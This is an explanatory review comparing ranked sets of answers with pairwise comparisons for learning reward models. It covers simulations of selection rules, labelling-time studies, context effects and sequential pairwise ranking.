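Lee and colleagues compared M-AUPO with three other rules in simulations. As the maximum number of answers shown per round (K) increased, the suboptimality gap shrank for M-AUPO and for the two rules that always show K answers. It didn't shrink for the best-versus-reference rule, which always shows two. Every rule got the same number of rounds, so the simulated labeller read more answers under the rules that showed larger sets.

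### The set-up

In the synthetic test, each of 100 prompts has a pool of 100 answers (N = 100), and five features describe each answer (d = 5). The labeller is a program that ranks the shown set according to the Plackett–Luce model. A run lasts 200 rounds, and the results are averages over 20 runs. M-AUPO competes with these rules:

- **DopeWolfe**, the method by Thekumparampil and colleagues, designs the sets in advance.
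- **Uniform** shows K answers drawn at random from the pool.
- **Best&Ref** shows the answer with the highest estimated reward and one drawn at random from the pool. Lee and colleagues model it on GSHF and XPO, but it has neither XPO's exploration bonus nor a penalty for leaving the reference policy.

All four rules update the weights in the same way, so they differ only in the answers they show. As a stand-in for the final gap, Lee and colleagues plot how far the answer the learner ranks highest after each round falls short of the best answer, averaged over all rounds so far. A rule that learns quickly at the start therefore looks better than one that catches up later.

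### A larger K helps the rules that use it

Lee and colleagues ran M-AUPO with K set to 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10, and the gap after the same number of rounds shrank as K rose. DopeWolfe and Uniform, which picks sets at random, also improved between K = 2 and K = 5, so much of the benefit comes from the longer rankings themselves. Lee and colleagues take DopeWolfe's improvement as a sign that its published error bound, which gets worse as K grows, is loose.

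Lee and colleagues write that on the real datasets the gap shrinks with K for "all methods", but any such change for Best&Ref must be due to chance. They didn't simulate a version of Best&Ref that shows the answer it rates best beside several reference answers.

For K = 5, the gaps after 200 rounds were:

| Rule | Learning from whole rankings | Learning by rank-breaking | Answers read |
|---|---|---|---|
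| DopeWolfe | 0.17 | 0.16 | 1,000 |
| Best&Ref | 0.14 | 0.13 | 400 |
| Uniform | 0.08 | 0.07 | 1,000 |
| M-AUPO | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1,000 |

With two answers, learning from the whole ranking and rank-breaking are the same calculation, so the difference between 0.14 and 0.13 for Best&Ref is probably noise. M-AUPO's lead over Best&Ref comes from both better selection and two and a half times as much reading. The comparison with Uniform is cleaner because M-AUPO and Uniform both show five answers. M-AUPO's selection cuts the gap relative to Uniform by half with whole rankings and by about 70% with rank-breaking.

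DopeWolfe's last place is harder to explain. Lee and colleagues point out that it treats each prompt separately, so it can't apply what it learned on one prompt to another. But random sets don't carry anything over between prompts either, and they did twice as well. Part of the problem may be the way Lee and colleagues adapted the method. When Thekumparampil and colleagues ran DopeWolfe on 30,000 Nectar questions, with a single design covering the sets from all of them, it beat random sets.

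### Pairs against pairs

Best&Ref and M-AUPO show the same number of answers only when K = 2, so their selection rules can be compared on equal terms only in that case. Lee and colleagues plot curves for it on four kinds of synthetic problem and two real datasets, but don't print the values. By their account, M-AUPO does better than Best&Ref throughout, so its advantage doesn't come only from showing more answers. They don't state how much of the lead at K = 5 remains at K = 2.

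A likely reason is that a random second answer often differs from the favourite in directions the learner has already explored, while M-AUPO searches for a pair that differs in less explored directions. The flat part of the logistic curve, which makes weak reference answers uninformative, is probably not the main reason. In these synthetic problems the feature vectors and the true weights have length at most 1, so no two rewards differ by more than 2, and the slope never falls below 0.105.

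### When the order of the rules changes

The four kinds of synthetic problem differ in how Lee and colleagues generate the answers' features, and two of them change the picture.

One setting repeats a single prompt in every round. DopeWolfe did slightly better than M-AUPO here, as Lee and colleagues expected, because it was designed for this case. It was also much slower. In the timing test, 200 rounds with K = 5 took DopeWolfe 150 seconds and the rank-breaking version of M-AUPO 1.1 seconds. The difference matters little with a human labeller, since even DopeWolfe took only 0.75 seconds per round, less time than a person needs to read a few answers.

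In the other problem, most answers' features are nearly at right angles to the true weights, so most rewards are close to zero. Uniform did much worse than M-AUPO here. A random set of five from a pool of 100 will usually contain few or none of the answers that reveal which direction is good, and ranking more answers does little to make up for choosing them poorly.

### Real answers, simulated rankings

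For the second test, Lee and colleagues took 5,000 prompts each from TREC-DL, a search dataset with 100 candidate answers per question, and Nectar, which has seven. They used Gemma 2B for the features (d = 2048) and a reward model based on Mistral 7B for both the rankings and the "true" rewards, so the test measures how well each rule recovers that model's rewards. Each run lasts 20,000 rounds, and the results are averaged over ten runs. They used only rank-breaking because it had done better in the synthetic test.

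M-AUPO again improved as K went from 2 to 7 on both datasets. For K = 3, the gaps at the end were as follows, on a scale that Lee and colleagues adjusted to make the datasets comparable:

| Rule | TREC-DL (N = 100) | Nectar (N = 7) | Answers read |
|---|---|---|---|
| DopeWolfe | 0.58 | 0.23 | 60,000 |
| Best&Ref | 0.33 | 0.21 | 40,000 |
| Uniform | 0.29 | 0.21 | 60,000 |
| M-AUPO | 0.22 | 0.17 | 60,000 |

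M-AUPO's lead over random sets is 24% on TREC-DL and 19% on Nectar, smaller than in the synthetic test. On Nectar, random sets of three did no better than Best&Ref's pairs, although the labeller read 50% more answers.

Lee and colleagues suggest that DopeWolfe did badly on TREC-DL because they let it examine only 1,000 of the 161,700 possible sets of three at each step. This can't be the reason on Nectar, where a pool of seven answers contains only 35 such sets.

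The test may also cover fewer than its 5,000 prompts. Lee and colleagues pick each round's prompt by drawing its index from an exponential distribution with a rate of 0.1, which makes prompts early in the list more likely. If the rate applies to the index itself, the average index is 10, and 20,000 rounds would reach only about the first 100 prompts.

### Why M-AUPO stops adding answers

In the synthetic test, the number of answers that M-AUPO shows levels off at about 20 as K grows:

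| Most answers allowed (K) | Shown, whole-ranking version | Shown, rank-breaking version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 30 | 16.2 | 19.9 |
| 50 | 18.8 | 22.4 |

The pool of available answers also affects how many M-AUPO shows. On TREC-DL, it showed 6.98 answers on average when allowed seven. On Nectar, where seven is the whole pool, it showed 4.76.

The reason is that M-AUPO scores sets by their value per answer. Suppose a set has n answers and its pairs are worth v on average. With rank-breaking, its score is v(n−1)/2. A new answer forms n new pairs, and it keeps the score from falling only if those pairs are worth on average at least

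$$\frac{n-1}{2n}\,v$$

The requirement is a quarter of v for a set of two, 40% for five and 47.5% for twenty. It rises as the set grows, while the candidates that meet it most easily have already joined. The remaining candidates tend to differ from the set mostly in directions the learner knows well, or to have estimated rewards so different that the outcome is predictable. M-AUPO runs out of good candidates sooner in a pool of seven.

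A lower average doesn't mean that the labeller's ranking would contain less information. In the four-answer example from the previous section, adding answer 3 would have raised the total value from 0.455 to 0.486 but lowered the value per answer from 0.152 to 0.122. M-AUPO stops when another answer would lower the average, which is sensible if reading is the main expense. The levelling off at about 20 therefore reflects how M-AUPO scores a set and isn't evidence that rankings of 30 answers are useless.

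### Designed sets with simulated and recorded rankings

Thekumparampil and colleagues had already varied the set size K from 2 to 4 and the number of rankings from 100 to 1,000, using simulated Plackett–Luce rankings on TREC-DL, Nectar and a set of COVID-19 search questions called BEIR-COVID. They measured *ranking loss*, the share of answer pairs that the learner's final order puts in the wrong order. Averaged over 100 runs, the loss fell as K rose with the number of rankings fixed, and DopeWolfe did better than random sets and two clustering methods on every dataset.

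The second test replaced the simulated labeller with the rankings that come with TREC-DL and BEIR-COVID. The loss again fell as K rose, for both random and designed sets. These rankings have no noise, because the same answers always come in the same order, so a set of ten gives 45 correct comparisons. This is the most favourable case for large sets, since a real labeller would probably make some careless mistakes in a long list. Both tests compare values of K at the same number of rankings, so a learner with K = 4 sees twice as many ranked answers as one with K = 2.

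### A vision-language model as the labeller

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* reports results that are much less favourable to large sets. It trains a simulated robot arm to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. The answers are pictures of the scene taken during the robot's attempts. The labeller is GPT-5.6 Luna, an AI model that reads images, and it ranks the pictures by how close the robot is to finishing. A reward model learns from the rankings, and the robot trains on the reward model's scores.

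Each method gets four queries in each of 182 training iterations, or 728 in total, with the pictures drawn at random. The table gives the robot's average success rate over five runs:

| Shown set and learning method | Drawer | Door | Button | Pictures shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 89% | 39% | 38% | 1,456 |
| Three, whole ranking | 74% | 40% | 22% | 2,184 |
| Three, rank-breaking | 83% | 44% | 36% | 2,184 |
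| Four, whole ranking | 86% | 48% | 41% | 2,912 |
| Four, rank-breaking | 84% | 52% | 45% | 2,912 |
| Five, whole ranking | 81% | 54% | 26% | 3,640 |
| Five, rank-breaking | 89% | 47% | 7% | 3,640 |
| True reward, no labeller | 86% | 100% | 88% | none |

Averaged over the three tasks, pairs succeed 55% of the time and the ranked sets 45% to 60%. Success doesn't improve steadily with K, even though the sets of five imply ten times as many comparisons as the pairs. With five runs and standard errors as large as 22 points, the results can't rule out a moderate benefit from larger sets, but they make a large one unlikely, at least for this labeller and random pictures. The drawer task can't show which method is better, because pairs already do as well as training on the true reward.

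*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* concludes that in each task at least one of the three set sizes matches or beats the other methods. That is a weak test, since the best of three noisy results will often beat a single one by luck. The claim also isn't quite true of the averages on the drawer task, where an older pairwise method that queries the model twice per pair reached 92% and the best whole-ranking result was 86%.

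Whether the learner used whole rankings or rank-breaking also made little difference. The only difference that was statistically significant at the usual threshold was on the button task with sets of five (26% against 7%, p = 0.045), and its p-value rose to 0.405 after correcting for multiple tests.

The choice of pictures seems to matter more. In a smaller test on the drawer task, with one query per iteration instead of four and K = 3, random pictures gave a success rate of 49% with whole rankings. Sets built from different stages of the task gave 93% over three runs, against 27% for random pictures in the same runs. Those were the three runs in which random pictures had done worst, so the true improvement is probably smaller than 66 points. However, 182 varied sets of three did about as well as 728 random pairs, using 546 pictures instead of 1,456. Nobody tested pairs of varied pictures,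 so the saving could come entirely from the variety rather than the third picture.

### Picking the best of many and keeping one pair

Developers often have a labeller or reward model pick the best of several answers, then store only the winner and one of the others as a pair. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, study how many answers to generate for each such pair. The labeller sees all of the generated answers, so K here is the size of both the pool and the shown set.

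They show that a larger K has two opposing effects. The first is that it makes the learned differences in reward bigger, so the order of the answers is easier to learn from little data. For example, when the losing answer comes from a separate random draw, an answer better than 90% of those the model would write gets a higher learned reward than one better than 50%. The difference is 0.59 for K = 2 and 8.8 for K = 16. It depends on where the answers rank, not on how much better one is, so the reward model recovers the order of the answers but not the sizes of the differences.

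The comparisons also become less varied. An answer from the worse half of the distribution wins a set of 16 once in 65,536 times, so the data contain almost no comparisons between two answers from that half. With pairs, a quarter of the comparisons are between two such answers.

In synthetic data, larger sets were therefore more accurate when there were few stored pairs, but K = 2 matched them at about 8,192 pairs. With 131,072, K = 2 was up to 10 points more accurate than K = 8. Pukdee and colleagues then used answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to UltraFeedback prompts, with a separate reward model as the labeller. Larger sets again helped when data were scarce, and 2,048 stored pairs with K = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with K = 2. With more data the difference disappeared, but K = 2 never did better than larger sets. They suggest this is because their test pairs, unlike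 the synthetic ones, didn't cover the whole range of answers evenly.

Whether the larger sets were cheaper depends on the unit:

| | K = 2 | K = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored pairs | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| Answers written and read | 16,384 | 32,768 |
| Comparisons needed to find the winners | 8,192 | 30,720 |

The larger sets need a quarter as many stored pairs, but twice as many answers. The last row assumes the labeller finds the winner by a knockout tournament, which takes 15 comparisons for 16 answers. Pukdee and colleagues estimate the labelling effort as log₂ K, or four, but that is the number of rounds, not comparisons. Their advice to use a larger K when labels are scarce therefore holds only if picking the best of 16 takes about as much effort as picking the better of two. They suggest this may be nearly true for images.

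The method also discards most of the information in the labeller's choice. Choosing one winner from 16 answers implies 15 comparisons, but the reward model is trained on only one of them.

### Other tests of lists against pairs

*Listwise* training methods learn directly from an ordering or weighting of several answers. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) compares such a method with ordinary DPO on six benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 43.7% to 46.2% with one model and from 36.8% to 40.0% with another. DPO learned from only two answers sampled from each list. But the listwise method also mixed several criteria of quality into its target, so the comparison doesn't show that the longer list caused the gain.

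*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested a method that compares groups of behaviours. The method used significantly more preferences than pairwise comparison, but its final reward fell between those of the other two methods tested, with no statistically significant difference.

Mistakes in the rankings may explain some of these weak results. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) changes the training objective to allow for them. The ordinary Plackett–Luce loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed ranking. The new objective gives this loss a weight of 1 − ρ and adds, with weight ρ, the loss for the ranking that the model finds least likely, which is always the reverse of the model's own order. If the model's current scores for A, B and C are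 2, 1 and 0, the ranking A, B, C has a loss of 0.72 and its reverse a loss of 3.72. With ρ = 0.1, the combined loss is 1.02. Widening the gaps between the scores lowers the loss for A, B, C but raises the loss for its reverse, which keeps the model from becoming too sure of any ranking.

They report that the correction makes little difference when the rankings are clean and helps most when errors affect the top places. It also makes larger lists more reliable when a reward model ranks answers from the policy in training. These experiments compare training with and without the correction, so they don't show whether lists beat pairs for the same amount of reading. The results do suggest that adding answers to a list can be risky without some protection against noise.

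### The same queries, but more reading

Almost all these comparisons hold the number of queries fixed, which favours the larger set:

| Work | Held equal | Answers read with pairs | Answers read with larger sets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, synthetic | 200 rounds | 400 | 2,000 (K = 10) | larger sets better |
| Lee and colleagues, TREC-DL | 20,000 rounds | 40,000 | about 140,000 (K = 7) | larger sets better |
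| Thekumparampil and colleagues | 1,000 rankings | 2,000 | 4,000 (K = 4) | larger sets better |
| *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* | 728 queries | 1,456 | 3,640 (K = 5) | no clear difference |
| Pukdee and colleagues | final accuracy | 16,384 | 32,768 (K = 16) | pairs need half the reading |

The simulated labellers follow the Plackett–Luce model exactly, and under that model long rankings give more information per answer read than pairs. Larger sets would therefore probably still beat pairs in Lee and colleagues' synthetic test if the pairs got 1,000 rounds instead of 200. Pukdee and colleagues' result doesn't contradict this, because their learner keeps only one comparison from each set. Only one labeller in the table, the vision-language model, could depart from the Plackett–Luce model and also had its full rankings passed to the learner. Even showing it two and a half times as many pictures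 brought no clear gain.

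## What larger sets ask of a human labeller

The theorems count a ranking of K answers as one query, whatever K is, and assume that every choice within it is as reliable as a choice between two. Studies contradict the first assumption, since examiners take more than eight times as long to rank ten essays as to compare two. There is much less evidence on the second. Rankings may still be the better use of a labeller's time, depending on how carefully people rank long lists.

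### How long one comparison takes

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) timed labellers as they compared two long answers to deliberately difficult prompts. Picking the better answer took 419 seconds. When labellers also marked the passages they disliked, the task took 455 seconds, 9% longer. Labellers therefore probably spent most of the seven minutes reading the prompt and both answers and thinking about them.

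Labellers work at very different speeds. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), each participant read 60 pairs of stories of about 500 words each and rated them on six qualities. The median time per pair was 108 seconds for the fastest participant and 418 for the slowest, and their pace stayed steady throughout. Reading 1,000 words in 108 seconds means reading more than 550 words a minute, so the fastest participant was probably skimming.

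The 21 evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) took less than a minute on average to judge an item for helpfulness or harmlessness. That average excludes pauses longer than 30 seconds, so it may miss some silent reading. Explaining each judgement aloud afterwards took about five more minutes.

### How time grows with the set

Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, measured response times for sets of different sizes, though the items were single words. Online participants either picked the most positive word in a set and labelled it positive or negative, or put the whole set in order and marked where the positive words ended. With K words, picking took about 4.01 + 0.63K seconds and ranking about −0.32 + 4.41K seconds:

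| Words shown | Picking one | Ranking all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.3 s | 8.5 s |
| 4 | 6.5 s | 17.3 s |
| 8 | 9.1 s | 35.0 s |

Individual times varied widely around these averages, and set size explained only 11% of the variation in picking times and 37% in ranking times.

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also simulated a learner that uses the responses to classify words. To reach 75% accuracy, it needed 1,310 single-word labels, 468 picks from sets of four or 191 rankings of four. Multiplying these counts by the measured time per response gives about 95 minutes for the labels, 51 for the picks and 55 for the rankings. Ranking took 59% fewer queries than picking but slightly more time.

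They calculate that the information gained per second peaks at three words for picking. For ranking, it keeps rising up to ten words, the largest set they considered. The ranking result assumes that people rank ten words as reliably as two. The simulated labellers did, because the program drew each word's score separately from the spread of human ratings.

### Examiners with pairs and packs of ten

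Exam essays are a better guide to long model answers than single words are, because a word takes only a moment to read. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, recruited 15 experienced examiners to judge English essays by 16-year-olds. Each examiner compared 100 pairs and ranked eight packs of ten. A pair took 3.65 minutes, or 1.8 minutes per essay read, and a pack took 30.58 minutes, or 3.1 minutes per essay read.

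They left out one examiner whose judgements didn't fit the others' and fitted a Plackett–Luce model to the rest. They then deleted judgements at random to see how good the scores would be with less work. This makes it possible to compare the two methods at roughly equal human time:

| Method | Hours per 1,000 essays | Readings of each essay | Reliability | Correlation with another essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
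| Pairs | 122 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Packs of ten | 102 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Pairs | 304 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Packs of ten | 306 | 6 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

*Reliability* is the estimated share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. The last column shows how well the scores agree with the marks the same students received for a similar essay in another exam.

Packs of ten are much more reliable, but pairs agree better with the other essay. This is partly because Walland and Benton used different essays for each method, so that nobody would read faster the second time. Ordinary marks also predicted the other essay less well in the packs' sample (0.60 against 0.64), which accounts for almost half the gap in the bottom two rows. The differences in correlation between pairs and packs are not statistically significant.

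The reliability figures depend on the Plackett–Luce model describing the examiners correctly. If tired examiners ranked by something superficial, such as length, their rankings could agree with each other but reflect quality poorly. Reliability would then be high and the correlation low, as in the table, though the difference in samples could also produce this pattern.

Trained people can rank much longer lists. For England's exams regulator, Holmes, Black and Morin (2017), in *Marking reliability studies 2017*, had examiners rank 60 history answers as a single set. The examiners first learned the order of a few "anchor" answers that showed clear levels of quality, then placed each new answer between two anchors. Ranking took about as long as ordinary marking, and the orders from both methods matched the principal examiner's about equally well. Comparing pairs took much longer, although Holmes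 and colleagues found signs that far fewer pairs would have predicted other results just as well.

No study seems to have compared pairs with larger sets of language-model answers at equal human time. Walland and Benton come closest.

### What developers have asked labellers to do

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-known case of ranking in practice. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had about 40 contract labellers rank four to nine answers per prompt "to speed up comparison collection". Ranking four answers gives six comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so one ranking for each of the 33,000 prompts would give between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

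Counting comparisons per hour overstates the speed of ranking larger sets, because the 36 overlapping comparisons from a ranking of nine are worth only about 12 separate duels. The training loss, as Ouyang and colleagues write it, also averages over the pairs in each ranking, so a ranking of nine gets no more weight than a ranking of four.

Their labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a second group, who produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. In earlier work on summaries, researchers agreed 73% of the time. If every pair were equally difficult, 72.6% agreement would mean that each labeller picks the more popular answer 84% of the time. The figures don't show whether agreement falls as sets get larger.

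*Is ChatGPT a Better Explainer than My Professor?* (2024) used Kendall's tau to measure how well three annotators agreed when ranking three explanations. Tau is the share of pairs that two people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Two of the annotators had a tau of 0.42, so they agreed on 71% of pairs, about as often as the InstructGPT labellers. Agreement among all three was only 0.167, or about 58% of pairs if this is also a tau. Three people are too few to tell whether the third answer or the third annotator caused the difference.

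Even a label for a single pair may not reflect a settled preference. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), experimenters secretly swapped annotators' stated preferences, and the annotators didn't notice. Reward models trained on the unstable labels showed no visible change on standard measures.

Some developers have gone back to pairs. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset has 40,476 preference samples, each with two answers judged by up to three annotators. An earlier dataset in the series had already cut the number of answers per prompt from four to two, to reduce the annotators' mental load and improve their ratings. Having three people judge the same pair takes as much reading in total as having one person rank six answers, and it also shows where people disagree.

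### When a third answer reverses a preference

In the Plackett–Luce model, the odds between two answers don't depend on what else is in the set. Psychologists and marketing researchers have found several *context effects* that break this rule. *Deep Architectures for Learning Context-dependent Ranking Functions* (2018) describes three of them:

- In the attraction effect, an option becomes more popular when people see it next to a similar but slightly worse one.
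- In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular when a more extreme one makes it look like the middle choice.
- In the similarity effect, two similar options split the support that one of them would have received alone.

*Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes the standard test of the attraction effect, which dates from a 1982 study by Huber and colleagues. One group chooses between two comparable products, for example a cheap one and a good one. A second group sees the same two products and a decoy that is clearly worse than one of them but not the other.

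A made-up example shows what this could do to preference data. Someone asks how to fix a dripping tap. Answer A is short and clear. Answer B is longer and more thorough. Answer C is as long as B but less thorough. One hundred labellers choose between A and B, and another hundred choose from all three:

| Shown set | Choose A | Choose B | Choose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 55 | 45 | |
| A, B and C | 40 | 55 | 5 |

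Hardly anyone picks C, but its presence makes B look thorough and reverses the majority between A and B.

A Plackett–Luce model can't represent both rows. The first row implies that A's reward minus B's is ln(55/45) = 0.20, and the second implies that it is ln(40/55) = −0.32. Across all 200 responses, A wins 95 times and B wins 100 times, so a learner that fits the model to them estimates a difference of −0.05. If the learner had shown the set of three to 300 people instead of 100, its estimate would be −0.18. Collecting more data only narrows the margin of error around a value that still depends on how often the learner showed each set.

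The sets a selection rule picks could therefore influence which answer it ranks best. This could plausibly happen with M-AUPO, which can add a near-copy of an answer already in the set. If the copy is slightly worse, the attraction effect would help the original but the similarity effect would take votes from it, so a developer couldn't correct for near-copies with a simple adjustment.

It isn't clear how much context effects matter in practice. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites human studies in which the attraction effect was negligible or even reversed, depending on how the decoy compared with the other options. A decoy that was worse than both options made little difference. Most of the classic experiments also describe options by a few attributes, such as price and quality, but a long answer can't be described so simply.

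The other options in a set can sway AI labellers too. In the hiring study, a decoy candidate made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more likely to choose the candidate who was clearly better than the decoy, and GPT-4 also showed strong signs of the compromise effect. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) found that adding or removing irrelevant options changed language models' preferences significantly. The models also often gave different verdicts when the order of two options was reversed, so a developer who uses an AI judge needs to shuffle the answers.

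*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) describes a test of whether the other answers in a set affect preference data. It shows a Llama 3 judge the answers A, B and C, replaces C with D, and checks whether the order of A and B reverses. A single reversal by a human labeller would be weak evidence of an effect, because someone who prefers A 60% of the time will give different verdicts in 48% of pairs of trials even if the third answer has no effect.

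### Too many options

*Choice overload* is the idea that too many options make people choose badly or not at all. In the best-known experiment, published by Iyengar and Lepper in 2000, a shop displayed either 24 jams or six. About 3% of the shoppers who stopped at the large display bought a jam, compared with 30% at the small one. Ten years later, Scheibehenne and colleagues combined the results of 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero, though results varied widely. Chernev and colleagues responded in 2015 with another meta-analysis, which found overload under certain conditions, such as when the options are complex or people don't know what they want.

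Ranking several long answers to an unfamiliar question probably meets both conditions. But these experiments mostly measure whether people buy something and how satisfied they are, and a paid labeller can't decline to choose. Overload would be more likely to show up as careless rankings. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) cites older psychological research in which people facing complex decisions looked at only part of the information. A labeller with eight long answers might judge them by length or formatting, and the rankings would then be consistent but wrong.

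### Building a ranking from pairs

A learner can also get rankings without ever showing more than two items at once. SeqRank, by Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, does this for clips of robot behaviour. They chose pairs because they consider it hard for people to remember several clips at once. SeqRank has two versions:

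1. In the sequential version, the labeller compares each new clip with the one before it.
2. In the root version, the labeller compares each new clip with the best one so far.

If the labeller prefers A to B and B to C, SeqRank adds "A beats C" to the training data without asking. For long chains, the sequential version produces an average of about 1.39 pairs per comparison and the root version about 2. For ten clips, the formulas give 1.34 and 1.57.

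The added pairs rely on transitivity. Hwang and colleagues explicitly assume this, and also that the labeller never makes mistakes. If several people with different tastes contribute to one chain, as the pizza eaters might, SeqRank can add a pair that most of them disagree with. Having one labeller complete each chain avoids this problem.

Random mistakes do less harm than one might expect, at least in the sequential version. Take answers A, B and C with rewards 2, 1 and 0 and a labeller who follows the Bradley–Terry model. The labeller says that A beats B and B beats C 53% of the time, and the reverse of both 7% of the time. When SeqRank infers a preference between A and C, it is therefore right 88% of the time, as often as a direct comparison would be. The inferred preference adds no information, however, because a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the two original comparisons would already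 predict it.

The root version is biased toward clips shown later. Suppose three clips are equally good and the third faces the winner of the first two. SeqRank records two wins for the third clip if it wins but only one loss if it loses, so it seems to win two thirds of its comparisons. A random order spreads this advantage evenly over the clips, but a developer who always showed the newest model's clips last would overrate that model.

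Hwang and colleagues tested both versions with 35 people. Five participants trained a simulated robot from scratch with 200 comparisons. The root version earned 47.7% more reward than ordinary pairs, and the sequential version 38.6% more. On a satisfaction scale from one to five, participants gave ordinary pairs 2.20, the sequential version 3.00 and the root version 3.93. They found it convenient to compare each clip with their favourite. The tests held the number of comparisons equal, so the time saved is unknown, but a chain of 200 comparisons uses 201 clips, compared with 400 for ordinary pairs.

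Inserting each new item into a sorted list gives far more pairs per comparison. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this by binary search, comparing the new item with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on. The method obtained 11.33 pairs per comparison and did better than SeqRank in simulations. But an early mistake puts the item in the wrong half of the list. Finding a place in a list of 15 takes four comparisons, and a labeller who is right 84% of the time gets all four right only about half the time.

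Sorting also worked for medical images. In *Decreasing Annotation Burden of Pairwise Comparisons with Human-in-the-Loop Sorting* (2022), raters ordered 50 images with about 210 comparisons instead of the 1,225 needed to compare every pair. An expert spent 3.2 seconds on each comparison instead of 1.2, possibly because sorting leaves out many of the easy ones. Total time still fell from 25 minutes to 11, and agreement between raters rose slightly.

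### When a larger set saves time

A simple model can combine reading and deciding. Suppose a labeller spends time *a* reading each answer and time *b* on each comparison between two answers already read. A query then takes

$$aK + b\,C(K)$$

where C(K) is the number of comparisons. Naming a winner takes K − 1 comparisons. Ranking takes 1 comparison for two answers, 3 for three, 7 for five and 22 for ten, if the labeller sorts efficiently.

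Walland and Benton's times for pairs and packs of ten imply that *a* is about 1.5 minutes and *b* about 0.7 minutes, so a comparison takes half as long as reading an essay. (Two measurements can always fit two unknowns, so this doesn't show that the model is right.)

Dividing the information in a ranking of equally good answers by the time it takes gives the information per hour. The table shows how this compares with pairs:

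| Time per comparison | K = 3 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.56 | 2.17 | 2.83 |
| half the time to read an answer | 1.30 | 1.60 | 1.68 |
| the same | 1.17 | 1.36 | 1.33 |
| 3 times as long | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.93 |
| 5 times as long | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

Ranking larger sets is worthwhile when reading takes most of the labeller's time. Pairs beat every larger set only if a comparison takes more than about 3.7 times as long as reading an answer. With the examiners' times, a set of five answers (K = 5) gives most of the benefit, and doubling it to ten adds only 5%.

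In this model, naming only the winner of a larger set never gives more information per hour than picking the better of two, because reading time grows with K while the information barely grows. Picking the best of three can give more if every query also takes a fixed time, such as the time to read a long prompt. That fixed time must exceed *a* + 2*b*, which is about 2.9 minutes for the examiners' values. In the word experiment, the fixed time of four seconds is large compared with 0.63 seconds per word, which is why picking from three words did better than picking from two.

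The sequential version of SeqRank saves much of the same time with pairs. If the labeller remembers the previous answer, each comparison takes *a* + *b* instead of 2*a* + *b*. With the examiners' values, this gives 1.67 times as much information per hour as fresh pairs, about the same as ranking ten answers.

The model still assumes that labellers judge as carefully in a large set as in a pair. If their impressions of each answer become noisier, the information they provide falls in inverse proportion to the square of the noise. A 30% rise in noise would erase the advantage of ranking ten essays. A labeller who would order two answers correctly 84% of the time when shown only those two would then do so 78% of the time. This drop would be easy to miss, and the timing studies didn't measure it.
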